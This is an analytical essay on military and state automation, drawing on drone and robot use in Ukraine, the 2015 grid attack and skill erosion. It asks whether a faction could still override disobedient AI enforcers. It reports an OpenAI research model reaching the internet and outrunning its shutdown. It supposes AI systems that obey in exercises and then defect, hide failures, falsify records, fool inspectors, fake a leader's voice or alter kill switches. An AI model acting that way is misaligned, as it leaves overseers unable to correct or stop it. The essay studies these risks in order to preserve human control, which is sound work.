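A state could lose its last forty technicians to retirement, without any AI system asking for their dismissal, if it bought more machines and recruited fewer people each year because an enemy was doing the same. The war in Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, shows how far two armies have automated under such pressure, and in what order. By December 2026 drones caused most of the casualties, and on some parts of the front ground robots carried most of the supplies. But people still controlled most of these machines, and Ukraine was still short of soldiers.

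### The share of losses that drones cause

Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and 25 October 2026, or about 1,000 a day (ArmyInform, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July that drones accounted for about 95 per cent of Russian losses along the front line (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, put the share at 96 per cent for March (Euromaidan Press, *96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones*, 2026).

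Healey and Fedorov both seem to have used Ukrainian data, so Healey's figure probably doesn't confirm Fedorov's independently. The Ukrainian ministry counted 33,989 drone casualties in March, which is 96 per cent of about 35,400, and Healey's total was just over 35,000. Ukraine counts losses that it can confirm on video (ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026)). Drones film their own attacks, unlike howitzers, so this method may well overstate the drones' share.

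Other estimates are lower. Latvian intelligence attributed 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides to drones, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in February that drones caused up to 60 per cent of "fire damage", which may include vehicles and buildings as well as people. It seems safe to say that drones cause most casualties, but 95 per cent is best read as Ukraine's own figure for Russian losses.

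Most of the drones have human pilots, who can refuse an order as a rifleman can, so these percentages don't measure how much AI does. But with drones, it takes fewer people to do a given amount of damage. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces have 2.5 per cent of the military's personnel and make 35 per cent of the hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda. A ruler with a force like this would have fewer people to keep loyal than Hume's tyrant, who needed the good opinion of a whole guard, and this would be true well before AI systems controlled the drones.

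### From watching to carrying to attacking

Ukrainian soldiers first used cheap commercial drones to watch the enemy and soon adapted them to carry explosives, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025.

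By late 2023 attack drones had made driving anywhere near the front extremely dangerous, so Ukrainian units began experimenting with ground robots to bring up food and ammunition and take back the wounded. Drones now dominate a strip 15 to 20 kilometres deep on the busiest sectors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now*. Robots haul supplies through it while soldiers walk, and some positions take three days to reach on foot.

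Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. One brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in a month, which the Lowy Institute compares to 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. In November a battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of front-line supply for the Third Army Corps (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). That corps uses robots more eagerly than most, so the national share is probably lower.

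Automating assault began later and has gone less smoothly. Ukraine made its first documented attack using only robots in December 2024, according to another Lowy Institute article. In 2026 NC13, a specialised unit of the Third Army Corps, reported more than 60 robot assaults and special operations in nine months. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said in an interview (Tucha 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*) that destroying a dugout used to take up to eight people and now takes two ground robots full of explosives. The unit advertises 6,000 lives saved, but Zinkevych says this is the number of people it did not have to send, many of whom would presumably have survived.

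Ukraine also sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian lines without any soldiers, but Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). In Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps' offensive that autumn, robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers before infantry rode in on armoured trucks to hold the ground (Axe, 2026, *Armored assaults aren't dead*).

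### The last 500 metres

AI is most common at the end of an attack. A pilot flies the drone towards the target, and software steers it in. Forces News describes the last 500 metres as the stretch where human involvement is smallest. The main reason for using AI there is jamming, which can cut the radio link between pilot and drone just before impact. A drone that can steer itself may still hit. According to Trench Art, this guidance spread widely among small short-range drones from 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

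Software also helps to find targets. According to one description quoted in a Radio Svoboda report on AI in the Ukrainian forces, it can pick out a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not have seen. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack a target entirely on their own. A developer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said both sides already had that ability but seldom used it. The developer expected wider use within 18 months.

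That prediction looks reasonable. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't show that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

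AI has only begun to take over the driving of ground robots. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. The crew had to map the route beforehand and watched for mines and Russian drones along the way. In December the Achilles brigade and the manufacturer Tencore announced a combat mission with a similar aim (Militarnyi, *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*, 2026). The mission had a 17-hour route, and Tencore called it the first of its kind in the world. Three weeks earlier, the company had said only "maybe" about its first combat mission (Katola, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, 2026).

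### Work that still needs people

Zinkevych's men once used one machine-gun robot to defend a position for a month and a half. Nobody stayed at the position, but the robot needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. Drones also need people to charge them, arm them and bring them to a launch site. Officers still plan the operations and decide which bunker the robots attack first and when the infantry follows.

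Human soldiers also still clear and hold ground. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 Ukrainian scouts were still searching houses for small groups of Russians who had slipped into towns. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, says robots already reduce casualties but cannot replace people at scale, according to the Atlantic Council. A platoon commander who uses robots told The Independent much the same.

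This order of automation is awkward for a faction that wants to control its own country. Machines in Ukraine are best at destroying things and worst at searching houses and staying in a place, which are closer to most of what a police force or garrison does. A faction that dismissed its soldiers in late 2026 could have bombed a rebellious city but would have struggled to run it.

If a robot needs servicing every two days, its mechanics can disable it by staying at home. A faction would therefore still have some fallback capacity, as long as the mechanics were loyal to it and the robots could not force them to work. It would lose this protection once robots could repair each other.

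Many of the drones and robots in Operation Vivaldi relied on Starshield, a satellite service that the American company SpaceX provides to governments, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. A faction that controlled its robots through such a service would depend on the supplier as well as the machines. But if the robots could not work without the connection, the faction could also stop them without fighting, provided it could persuade the supplier to cut the connection.

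### Police stations and offices

There is much less evidence about replacing police and officials. Police forces use software to match faces and read number plates, and some send drones ahead of a patrol car, but officers still make the arrests. Office work should be easier to automate because it needs no robots. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income and sent out demands with little human checking. The government used this method for more than three years before abandoning it, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme neither fair nor legal. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, and there were still plenty of officials who could undo it. Still, faults in an automated office may go unnoticed for much longer than faults in automated front-line defences, which the enemy finds within days.

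### How the ratchet works

An army that uses some machines could end up unable to do without them through a ratchet of five steps.

1. An enemy automates, and whoever waits is punished for it. Ukrainian units put robots on supply runs because drones kept killing drivers. A commander who refused to use robots would simply have lost more drivers.
2. Recruitment and training shrink. Once a robot does a job, a finance ministry will ask why it should pay to train people for the same job. Fedorov believes that sensors, automated machine-gun turrets and drones could replace much of the infantry now at the front. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, argues that units with ground robots could manage with less infantry.
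3. Senior people retire without successors. A gap in recruitment this year becomes a shortage of experienced sergeants fifteen years later.
4. Doctrine and equipment stop fitting people. Ukraine's supply robots have no driver's seat. Planners who can count on robots may also put a position where human porters could not keep it supplied, and may design depots and radio procedures that only machines can use.
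5. Going back becomes dangerous. An army that withdraws its machines to retrain people will be weak for some time, and the enemy may attack while it is. The longer it has relied on machines, the longer that period lasts.

The war is good evidence for the first step but only weak evidence for the fourth. Ukraine is still recruiting. It wants robots largely because it cannot find enough soldiers, and its drone units have trained many pilots and mechanics for work that was not a profession in 2021. The second and third steps are more likely in a country at peace, where a smaller army looks like a way to save money.

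### A force that stops recruiting

Suppose a force of 100,000 loses 12 per cent of its members each year to retirement, resignation and injury, and recruits nobody. After *n* years it has

100,000 × 0.88ⁿ

| Years without recruits | People left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88,000 |
| 3 | about 68,000 |
| 5 | about 53,000 |
| 10 | about 28,000 |

The force takes almost five and a half years to halve, but its training system could disappear much sooner, leaving less time to change course. Recruit schools have no students from the first day, and within a year or two the instructors will have found other work and the ministry may have sold the barracks. After three years the force still has two-thirds of its people but perhaps no way to train more.

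Recovery is slow even with the schools intact. The force used to need 12,000 recruits a year to stay at 100,000. Suppose the government reopens every school at its old size after five years without recruits. In the first year, 12,000 people join and about 6,300 of the remaining 53,000 leave, so the force grows by only 5,700. After another five years it has about 75,000 people, and most of its recent recruits have never served under an experienced sergeant. If the government had instead dissolved the force, as the Americans did in Iraq, it would have had to start from almost nothing.

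Small specialisms are at greater risk than the totals suggest. If only three people know how to shut down a particular system, and each has a 12 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three have gone is about 11 per cent after five years and 38 per cent after ten. Their loss would barely change the headcount of a force of 100,000. These figures understate the risk, because skills fade when machines do the work and those who stay may no longer be able to do the job.

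### Erosion of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, makes a broader form of this argument under the name "erosion of control". Companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI because those that hesitate fall behind. Each transfer makes sense at the time. Eventually the systems are so deeply involved in the economy and the state that withdrawing them would cause great harm, and human control is mostly a formality.

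The argument relies only on competition, which is plainly at work in Ukraine. It does not require a coup, a rebellion or even a misaligned AI at the start, which makes it more plausible than a story in which machines suddenly revolt. But it doesn't establish how fast control erodes, or that control must erode completely. A country might automate its army's supply runs and still keep human police for decades.

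Russia's supply lines offer some evidence that an army can reverse automation. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The figure is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally for the whole war is only 3,213. If the account is broadly right, Russia could reverse one step of automation quickly because it still had the soldiers and vehicles, which an army that had automated further would have lacked.

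### What could slow it down

Cost does little to slow automation in wartime. Ukraine's ground robots cost from about $1,000 to $64,000, according to The Independent, and many never come back from a mission, but a country short of soldiers will usually pay for them. A peacetime army has less reason to automate quickly. NV reports that Travis Metz, who leads the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, said in July that Ukraine would make six or seven million small attack drones in 2026. His programme will have ordered slightly fewer than 200,000 by February 2027.

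The unreliability of drones is a stronger reason to keep soldiers. When Russian troops attacked in fog on 13 November 2026, the number of soldiers that Ukraine's drone forces counted as hit fell to 437, from 688 the day before (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). An army with no infantry would have nothing else to use in fog. One Ukrainian drone unit that tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. That was before the guidance spread so widely, so engineers have presumably fixed some of the faults, and each improvement removes a reason to keep soldiers.

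Jamming has pushed armies towards autonomous drones. Russia first responded to it by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio noise cannot affect. The other response was AI guidance, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) explains why jamming may be losing its effect against it. If a drone can finish its attack without a signal from its operator, the operator may be unable to call it back. A faction could also be unable to stop its own disobedient machines by jamming them, because its engineers would have spent years designing them to withstand jamming.

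Soldiers might resist their own replacement, as the Janissaries did with great success for decades. There is little sign of this in Ukraine, where robots mostly take over the jobs that get people killed. Zinkevych drove an ambulance and led assaults before he started working with robots. Officers in a peacetime army would have more to lose, including careers and pensions, and might lobby hard to keep their regiments. A faction that saw those officers as rivals would probably see such lobbying as another reason to get rid of them.

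### Promises to keep people in control

Law could also slow the shift from partial to total replacement, if it required a role for people that governments could not easily remove. The best-known American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is weaker than that. The version reissued in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define which levels are appropriate or ban weapons that select their own targets. Senior officials must approve some such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

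The directive is also the department's own policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite or rescind it without a vote in Congress. It therefore restrains the secretary much less than the officers below.

International promises are vaguer still. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (Voice of America, 2026). In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither government explained how the other could check human involvement or what counts as involvement. The term could therefore cover a general who sets the aims of a campaign and then leaves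 every attack to AI.

Such promises may still do some good. An officer can cite a rule when refusing an order, and the rule obliges an army to keep training people who understand its weapons. But a faction that seizes the state also takes over the offices that issue and cancel the rules.

### Why approving strikes is not an override

Suppose a government keeps its promise in the strictest way, and no AI system may attack until a human officer has approved the target. The officer can then stop any strike the system proposes. This protects the people who would be attacked, but it gives the officer far less control than an override would.

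A veto only works on actions that the system submits for approval. If AI enforcers refuse to defend a border or arrest a minister, there is no strike to veto. If they attack without requesting approval, the approval button does nothing, because it is part of the same software that has stopped obeying. The officer might notice the disobedience, which is the first condition of an override, but that depends on what the system displays. The officer also has no separate channel to other forces, no troops, and nobody to do the enforcers' work afterwards, and adding more officers in the same position would not change that.

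Approving strikes can also become a habit. Ukraine's drones cause about 1,000 Russian casualties a day. If an AI system proposed 1,000 strikes a day to one officer working an eight-hour shift, the officer would have about 29 seconds for each. Like an uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, the officer would understand very few of the decisions and would mostly approve what the system recommended. More officers would help, but an army that automates to save people is unlikely to assign enough of them.

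Officers who approve the AI's attacks could block the faction's orders to attack its opponents, as some South Korean officers slowed their president's troops, but they would not give the faction a force it could use to override a disobedient AI. The faction might therefore dismiss them as soon as it felt safe.

### Automating to win a war and automating to purge rivals

Ukraine automated to fight a foreign enemy, and combat with that enemy tested every machine Ukraine built. Commanders learned from the loss of 28 robots that failed to reach the Russian lines. Ukrainian officers wanted to keep their soldiers alive, so as machines took over the most dangerous work, the army moved people to other jobs and retained their experience.

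A faction that automates to get rid of rivals has different priorities. It would probably start with senior officers because they could organise a coup, even though they are the hardest people to replace. It could make cuts in an afternoon that would take more than five years at a loss of 12 per cent a year. The hurry to forestall a coup would also leave little time for testing. Exercises could reveal whether the robots worked in fog or drove into ditches, but would give little warning of systems that obeyed during the exercises and meant to stop later.

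Such a faction would be under less pressure from the first step of the ratchet, because no foreign army would put it at a disadvantage for keeping human soldiers. It could in principle stop halfway, with robots at the border and human police in the towns, and it might have to, since machines in 2026 were still poor at searching and guarding. The risk is that it would treat those police as a temporary inconvenience, stop recruiting them, and wait for better robots.

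## Manual control of Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and the upkeep of human skill

A faction waiting for better robots could still keep people who can do the work without them. Ukraine's regional electricity companies had such people on 23 December 2015, when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US government blames Russian state hackers for the attack.

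The fullest timeline is in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. At about 3:35 p.m., hackers disconnected 30 substations run by one regional company, Kyivoblenergo, for three hours. The company first thought that about 80,000 customers were affected. It later emerged that the hackers had struck two other regional companies within the same half-hour.

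All three companies switched to manual operation. Staff travelled to the substations and closed the breakers, the large switches that connect the lines. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to lecture notes from LMU (2026). Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators also cut the infected computers off from the grid. This presumably stopped the hackers from opening the breakers again.

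The blackout was small by national standards. It cut power to 225,000 customers in a country of more than 40 million people (Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security, George Mason University, 2016). A customer is usually a whole household or business, so more than 225,000 people lost power, but most Ukrainians noticed nothing. Nobody knows whether the companies would have had enough crews for a blackout ten times the size.

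Automation took much longer to restore than electricity. Two months after the attack, American investigators found all three companies still working under "constrained operations". The industrial security company Dragos says in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that they went without automation for almost a year. Dragos sells protection against such attacks and has some reason to stress the damage, but the official account supports at least the first two months. For that account, the investigators relied on interviews with staff at six organisations because they could not examine the technical evidence themselves.

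### Why the crews succeeded

The crews needed switches that still worked by hand. These companies were fairly automated, which SANS and E-ISAC think made them attractive targets, but they had kept the manual controls when they added remote ones. Engineers on site could not have operated breakers that accepted commands only from a computer.

The crews also had to know which breakers to close and in what order, and they had to be able to get into the substations. They had the keys, the roads were open, and no guards kept them out.

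How quickly the crews finished depended on how many there were. If each substation takes an hour, including the drive, ten crews can reconnect 30 substations in three hours, while three crews need ten.

Running a network by hand for months takes far more people than switching it back on. A company that had to keep one person at each of 30 substations day and night would need 144 people, each working 35 hours a week. It could manage with fewer if its customers accepted longer waits when a line failed. Ukraine's customers had to accept poorer service of some kind for months. A faction whose reserve could police the capital for a weekend, but not for months, would have a much weaker fallback than these companies had.

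Most of the five conditions for an override were easy to meet that afternoon. The companies could easily tell that they had lost control of their systems, because the power had gone out. They could reach their crews, the crews were willing, and the job required no force. The hardest condition was managing without the automation afterwards, and the companies met it because they still employed people who could run the grid manually.

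### The ironies of automation

Skill of this kind tends to disappear once a machine takes over the everyday work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using industrial control rooms as her main example. Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But automation has removed the ordinary work in which the operators could have practised for such an emergency.

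Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching screens may have become a novice again. Since people take over only when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual even though their skill has declined.

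Knowledge fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called to an emergency has to start without that preparation.

The loss of skill can stay hidden for a generation. Most of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. Ukraine's crews in 2015 may well have included people who had worked before remote control arrived. Similarly, if a faction automated its police, its first reservists would be former officers. They might perform well for ten or fifteen years on what they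 had learned before automation, but their replacements would have learned the job mostly by watching machines do it.

People are also bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A misaligned AI, however, would have good reason to make its failures as hard to notice as possible.

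Bainbridge's main remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. She foresaw the reaction and wrote, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." A simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast reactions, and none can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Trainers therefore have to teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

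She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual. People like to use a skill they are proud of. Watching a machine is dull and carries a lot of responsibility, so a reserve that never did real work might have trouble keeping its best members.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what happens to experienced doctors when they start working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the centres used the tool on some days and not on others.

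The researchers compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors who carried them out had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
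| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The share fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with about 184 expected at the old rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

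The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The falls were largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, where rates might have dropped somewhat anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

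The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than without it a few months earlier, although such tools generally help in randomised trials. The doctors may have become less careful even with the AI switched on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. On the other side, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

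If AI did cause the fall in Poland, regular practice may not be enough to prevent one. The doctors there still did almost half of their later examinations without AI, far more practice than most reservists would get. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Hospitals could probably correct such a lapse of attention faster than a real loss of skill, but someone would first have to notice it, which here took a count of results from 1,443 patients. A faction that sent its reservists out to practice without measuring how well they did might not notice a decline.

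### OpenAI's pause

Practice matters less when people only have to stop a machine and can leave its work undone. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and considered cases such as an aircraft in flight harder because somebody has to keep flying it. When OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September 2026, its situation was much closer to a simple shutdown than to an aircraft in flight.

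On 20 September a research model at the company gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed. The model kept running for about two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

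OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, its second pause in a few months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after an earlier escape had not been enough.

The longer stop worked partly because OpenAI could do without these models for a while. The company lost eleven days of research, but its main products, ChatGPT and the service for outside developers, ran as usual, 北京商报 reported. If the paused models had also been paying the staff and guarding the building, OpenAI would have had to find people to do both before switching the models off.

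In November the company described its current safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A halt that fast would have removed most of the two and a half hours in September, but not the 18 minutes before a reviewer received the alarm or the time a person needs to decide.

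OpenAI built Control Room so that the models' output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. That rule is sensible for research, but a faction would find it hard to adopt for its police, because any fault in the control system, or any saboteur who could reach it, would stop every robot. The faction couldn't easily tolerate this unless it had human officers to send out instead. Without them, it would be tempted to let the robots keep operating during a fault, and so lose one of the simplest ways of stopping them.

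### What a human reserve needs

Practice has to involve real work, because people learn from seeing the results of what they do. If a faction kept 2,000 former police officers in reserve and had each of them work without AI for 20 days a year, they would work 40,000 days in total, enough to keep about 110 officers on duty every day. The faction would have to leave them a district to police, although its machines could probably do the job more cheaply.

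The Polish trial also suggests a way to make sure people practice. On days without AI the tool switched off automatically, so a busy doctor did not have to choose to work without help. A faction could set fixed days on which a district's police work without AI, but it would need a switch that the AI did not control.

Buyers have to keep manual controls each time they replace equipment. Leaving the steering wheel out of a new vehicle or the keyhole out of a new lock saves money, but it leaves the reservists with less that they can operate. They also need maps, keys and lists of names that do not depend on the system they may have to replace. SANS and E-ISAC advise power companies to keep spare parts, arrange help from other companies and suppliers, and be able to run parts of the network separately while they repair the rest.

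Recruits have to arrive before the experienced specialists leave. At the 12 per cent yearly loss used earlier for a shrinking army, a team of forty needs about five recruits a year, and they should learn from someone who has done the work unaided. Otherwise the team could keep forty members for thirty years while losing almost all of its ability.

Money may be the hardest of these needs to protect. The table shows how likely the reserve is to last if a finance ministry has the same chance of closing it every year.

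| Chance of closure each year | Still there after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

These figures are illustrative, and the risk of closure would probably grow with each year without trouble. If AI trouble is more likely in the second decade than the first, a reserve with a 10 per cent yearly risk of closure will usually have closed before anyone needs it.

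One way around this is to give the reserve work that people value in ordinary years. Power companies need crews to repair lines and inspect equipment even when there are no attacks, and having those crews probably helped Ukraine more in 2015 than any plan for responding to a cyberattack. A faction could have its reservists respond to floods or police football matches. This would last only as long as the faction did not give those jobs to machines as well.

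### A grid does not resist

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that the crews who restored Ukraine's power met no physical resistance. The hackers tried to obstruct the recovery, but they worked remotely, through the companies' own equipment, and had nobody at the substations to hold a gate shut or arrest an engineer. If armed robots had been guarding the breakers, the same crews with the same skills would have needed an army to reach them.

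CISA advises companies to practise for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". A faction would similarly have to assume that its AI enforcers were working against it. But the enforcers might be able to watch the practice and learn how well the human reservists could manage without them.

The crews in 2015 also threatened nobody, whereas 2,000 officers who can police a district without machines could turn on a faction, which brings back the guardianship dilemma. The faction might therefore keep the engineers and dismiss the officers. It could then perhaps cut the power to its machines, but it would have nobody to police in their place.

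## Signs that a faction can still override its automated forces

A faction that kept its engineers but dismissed its police officers could handle the technical side of an override without having the officers to enforce it, and might not notice this while its AI enforcers obeyed. To find out whether it could still impose an order on them, it would have to check the things that matter in a fight, such as who has the keys to the fuel depot.

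The table lists practical checks for the five conditions of an override. A faction needs to pass every check. The rehearsal tests several conditions at once.

| What to check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who physically holds weapons stores, fuel, power and data centres | People who answer to the faction guard the sites and can shut them by hand | Machines guard the gates, or the locks open only through AI software |
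| Whether orders can travel without AI | The leader can reach every reserve unit by courier or simple radio, and the unit can tell that the order is genuine | Every order crosses a network that the AI systems run |
| Who checks the reports that reach the leader | Inspectors visit sites they have chosen themselves and report to the leader in person | AI systems write the reports and also supply the inspectors' data |
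| How many trained people remain and would obey | An unannounced call-up in the past year brought in enough people who could still do the work | The only figure comes from the payroll |
| When the faction last rehearsed a full stop | Within the past year, crews cut off the systems by hand and kept them off | Never, or only by sending the systems a command to stop |
| How long the faction could rule without the systems | Longer than it would need to install replacements | Police or payroll would collapse first |

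Orders must be verifiable as well as private. An AI system that can imitate the leader's voice could phone the reserve and tell everyone to stay home. Paper code books are slower to use but much harder to fake.

Inspectors can detect falsified records by checking a random sample of depots. Suppose AI systems have falsified the records of one depot in ten. An inspector who visits 20 depots at random and measures the fuel with a stick has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The chance falls to almost nothing if the systems book the inspector's travel and can refill the tanks before the visit.

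What the rehearsal shows depends on how the crews stop the machines. If the machines stop on the leader's order, he learns only that they obeyed one more order. Having an engineer open a breaker to shut down the data centre tests whether people can stop the machines without their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues propose an intermediate method, a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that is hard-coded and so does not depend on what a neural network learned in training. It could stop a system that would ignore an order to stop, provided the system had not found a way to alter the switch.

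The last check compares how long the faction could keep the country running by hand with how long it would take to replace its AI systems. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude with other companies' models, and nobody was resisting. A faction that could run the country by hand for only two weeks might defeat its automated forces but lose control of the country before replacements were ready.

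### What outsiders could see and what a faction could fake

Foreign governments and the faction's own citizens could check some of this. Satellite pictures show whether anyone lives in the barracks and who guards the depot gates. Budgets and job advertisements give some idea of whether the army still trains recruits. A full shutdown of the automated forces would be hard to hide because the patrols would vanish from the streets. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn who checks the leader's reports or whether he has a working private radio network. Even the leader can only guess how many people would obey, because nobody can observe that directly.

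A faction has reasons to look stronger than it is, since both its rivals and its AI systems might behave better if they expected to lose a fight. It could post uniformed guards at a gate they cannot unlock, count reservists who exist only on paper, like the ghost soldiers in Iraq, or film a rehearsal in which the AI systems had agreed in advance to stop. The most convincing evidence is slow and expensive to produce. For example, if human officers police a whole city for a month without AI while foreign journalists watch, their ability to do so is probably real.

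The leader may be the person most at risk of misjudging whether the faction can still override its automated forces. If AI systems keep the personnel files and arrange the inspections, they can make a decayed human reserve look healthy to him, even when a foreign analyst can see empty barracks in satellite images.

### A simple threshold

Let *H* be the human strength that the faction can actually use, *A* the strength of its automated forces, and *f* the human strength needed to disable each unit of automated strength. An override fails when

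H < f × A

Suppose the machines' strength, *A*, is 100 and the people's strength, *H*, is 40, and that people need a strength of *f* × *A* to prevail. If the faction's people hold the fuel and the power stations, they may be able to disable the machines without fighting most of them. In that case *f* might be 0.3, so they need a strength of 30 and prevail. If the machines hold the supplies, people have to beat them in open battle, and *f* might be 3. They then need 300 and fall far short. The threshold is *f* = 0.4, so with these forces the outcome depends on who holds the supplies.

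| Situation | H | A | f | Human strength needed | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People hold the supplies | 40 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | succeeds |
| The same, after five years without recruits | 21 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | fails |
| People hold the supplies, but the faction doubles its machines | 40 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | fails |
| Machines hold the supplies | 40 | 100 | 3 | 300 | fails |

The numbers are illustrative, and *f* would be very hard to estimate before a fight, but the formula still helps show which mistakes matter. For example, a ministry that counts soldiers and robots measures *H* and *A* but may never consider *f*.

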